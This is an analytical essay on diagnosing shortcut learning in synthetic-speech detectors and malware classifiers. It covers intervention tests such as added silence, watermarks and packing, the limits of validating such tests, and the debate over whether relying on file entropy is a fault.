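A detector can also fail a test because the files are unfamiliar, without relying on any shortcut. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, propose a way to distinguish the two in detectors of synthetic speech. Their framework uses three kinds of variable:

- Z, the traces that speech synthesis itself leaves in a recording, which a detector ought to use.
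- C_d, incidental results of how someone produced the fakes, such as the length of the silence at the start.
- C_i, outside influences such as a telephone codec, which affect genuine and fake speech alike.

A detector has a shortcut dependency if C_d is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation still varies with C_d when Z is fixed. Domain shift, by contrast, usually means that C_i differs between training and use, which harms almost any detector.

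Rubio and colleagues check the first condition by comparing the two classes in the data. To check the second, they change C_d while trying to leave Z intact, for example by adding four seconds of silence. They then measure the relative increase in detection cost, a weighted combination of misses and false alarms. They compare the detector RB-19 with DA-19, whose training data included recordings with the silence trimmed. The last two rows are calculated from the published costs and increases.

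| | RB-19 | DA-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on unaltered recordings | 0.004 | 0.203 |
| Relative increase, silence added before fakes | 63.73 | 0.49 |
| Relative increase, silence added before all recordings | 63.07 | −0.11 |
| Resulting cost, fakes altered | about 0.26 | about 0.30 |
| Resulting cost, all altered | about 0.26 | about 0.18 |

RB-19's cost rose to more than 60 times its original value, which Rubio and colleagues take as unambiguous evidence of a shortcut. The ratio is so large partly because the original cost was very small. When only the fakes had extra silence, RB-19's cost rose by about 0.26 and DA-19's by about 0.10, and RB-19's cost was still slightly lower. The case for a shortcut is still good, because adding silence to every recording hurt RB-19 but not DA-19. However, DA-19's independence from the shortcut came with a much higher cost on ordinary recordings.

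The networks also receive only about four seconds of sound, so the added silence could have pushed the speech out of the input. DA-19's stable cost suggests that enough speech remained, at least for that detector. An experimenter who inserts bytes at the start of a program has to check that they don't push the original content out of the malware detector's input.

Telephone codecs gave a different pattern. In one comparison the relative increase was 0.81 for RB-19 and 0.68 for DA-19, and Rubio and colleagues take this similarity as evidence of domain shift. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because detectors trained on the same data could share a shortcut and fail for the same reason. The comparison needs at least one detector known to be free of the suspected shortcut, which the balanced training sets are meant to provide.

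Much of this would apply to malware. Z would be the evidence of what the program does, C_d would include the packer and any filler, and C_i might be a new compiler version that affects both classes. Adding filler outside the code resembles adding silence, since the original evidence stays in the file. Packing is more like another intervention by Rubio and colleagues, which removed all sound below 2 kHz. That made every detector perform worse, including DA-19, and they attribute this to lost evidence instead of a shortcut. Packing both adds marks and hides code, so either could change the detector's verdict.

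The framework also assumes that C_d is linked to the label only by accident of the data. But malware authors pack their programs to hide code, which raises entropy, so part of the link between entropy and malware would exist however the data were collected.

### What validation cannot settle

A planted shortcut may be much easier to find than a natural one. Müller and Debus added an inaudible watermark to every fake recording in a training set. A detector trained on that set wrongly flagged 58% of genuine recordings when the watermark was added to them, while a detector trained on clean data flagged 0.3%. When they instead watermarked half of the training recordings in each class, the watermark changed the detector's false positive rate by less than one percentage point.

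They then tested a commercial detector whose vendor confirmed that its training data included many watermarked fakes. With the watermark, false alarms rose from 4 to 13 in 100 genuine recordings. If the same 100 recordings were used in both conditions, McNemar's test gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.049, depending on how many of the original four remained flagged. The detector caught nearly all fakes with or without the watermark because it had also learned other evidence. A test that easily detects the 58% effect might miss the effect in the commercial detector, and a sample of 100 recordings leaves little margin for detecting it.

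Commercial antivirus products add other layers, such as lists of known files, signatures and behaviour monitoring. A research model's reliance on a shortcut feature is therefore weak evidence of how such a product will classify a file. Testers also can't tell from the product's verdict alone which layer produced it.

Natural shortcuts also tend to come in groups. Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues examined eleven malware datasets in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?* and found scores above 99%, with a gap of only 5.6 percentage points between simple and complex models. They attribute this to a few dominant features, including some in EMBER. A detector can use one such feature in place of another, but a planted cue usually has no substitute, so planting two or three overlapping cues would make the validation more realistic.

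Another limit is that a test of entropy doesn't check for other shortcuts. *UNMASK* reduces this problem for text by having a language model propose cues as short yes-or-no rules. If a cue predicts the label in two separate parts of the data, the method edits examples to see whether the classifier uses it. Of ten cues that passed the data checks, one classifier used nine and another used six. On a sentiment task, the method found no cues in use. A language model could propose rules about headers or strings in programs, but it might miss cues that its training data doesn't describe.

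Results also depend on the period and source of the files. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) tested six Android malware detectors on apps from 2011 to 2023, training each on two years of apps and testing it on the next two. On apps from the AndroZoo repository, F1 scores ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% across periods. Each detector beat the others on some measure in at least one period, and the detectors tended to do well or badly on the same data. Validating a shortcut test on files from a single period can therefore give a poor idea of how it will perform on later files.

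Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive classifier that uses only the names of an app's code packages. It did about as well as the six detectors and sometimes better, even after they had removed duplicates, out-of-date labels and several other known biases. Package names can identify bundled libraries, so they carry a little more meaning than Tegegn and Rubin imply. Because the classifier can't use anything else, a test for reliance on package names should flag it, and a test that doesn't isn't worth running on other detectors.

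Researchers who study Windows malware can run a similar check by training detectors on one public collection, such as EMBER, and testing them on others, such as SOREL-20M. If a shortcut test ranks the same detectors differently on each collection, its ranking depends on the files as well as the detectors.

### Whether relying on entropy is a fault

Even a perfectly validated test would only establish that a detector uses entropy. Whether it should is a separate dispute.

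The argument for letting a detector use packing is that packing is evidence of malware where malware is packed more often than benign software. A detector that ignores it will miss some malware or need a lower threshold, and packed files offer little other evidence. Qaiser and colleagues deliberately let their network's packing estimate adjust its malware verdict. Because the estimate is explicit, engineers can inspect and correct it.

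Critics, including Mohammed and Zhang in *Beyond the Wrapper*, answer that the strength of the evidence comes from the training data. Müller and Debus accept that a watermark can be informative when nobody is trying to deceive the detector, but they add that an attacker can insert or remove it at will. The same objection applies to entropy, since some malware is already packed in ways that keep its entropy low.

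Missed malware and false alarms also harm different people. Suppose an office receives 10,000 new programs, of which 100 are malicious and 495 are benign and packed. A detector that uses entropy catches 90 of the malicious programs and flags 14% of the packed benign ones. One that doesn't use entropy catches 84 and flags 4%, and the two perform equally on everything else. Using entropy therefore catches six more malicious programs but raises about 50 more false alarms, roughly eight for each extra catch. The office may well accept that. But a small company whose packed installer is among the 50 gains nothing from the six extra catches, and has to persuade the vendor to correct the verdict while its customers see a malware warning.
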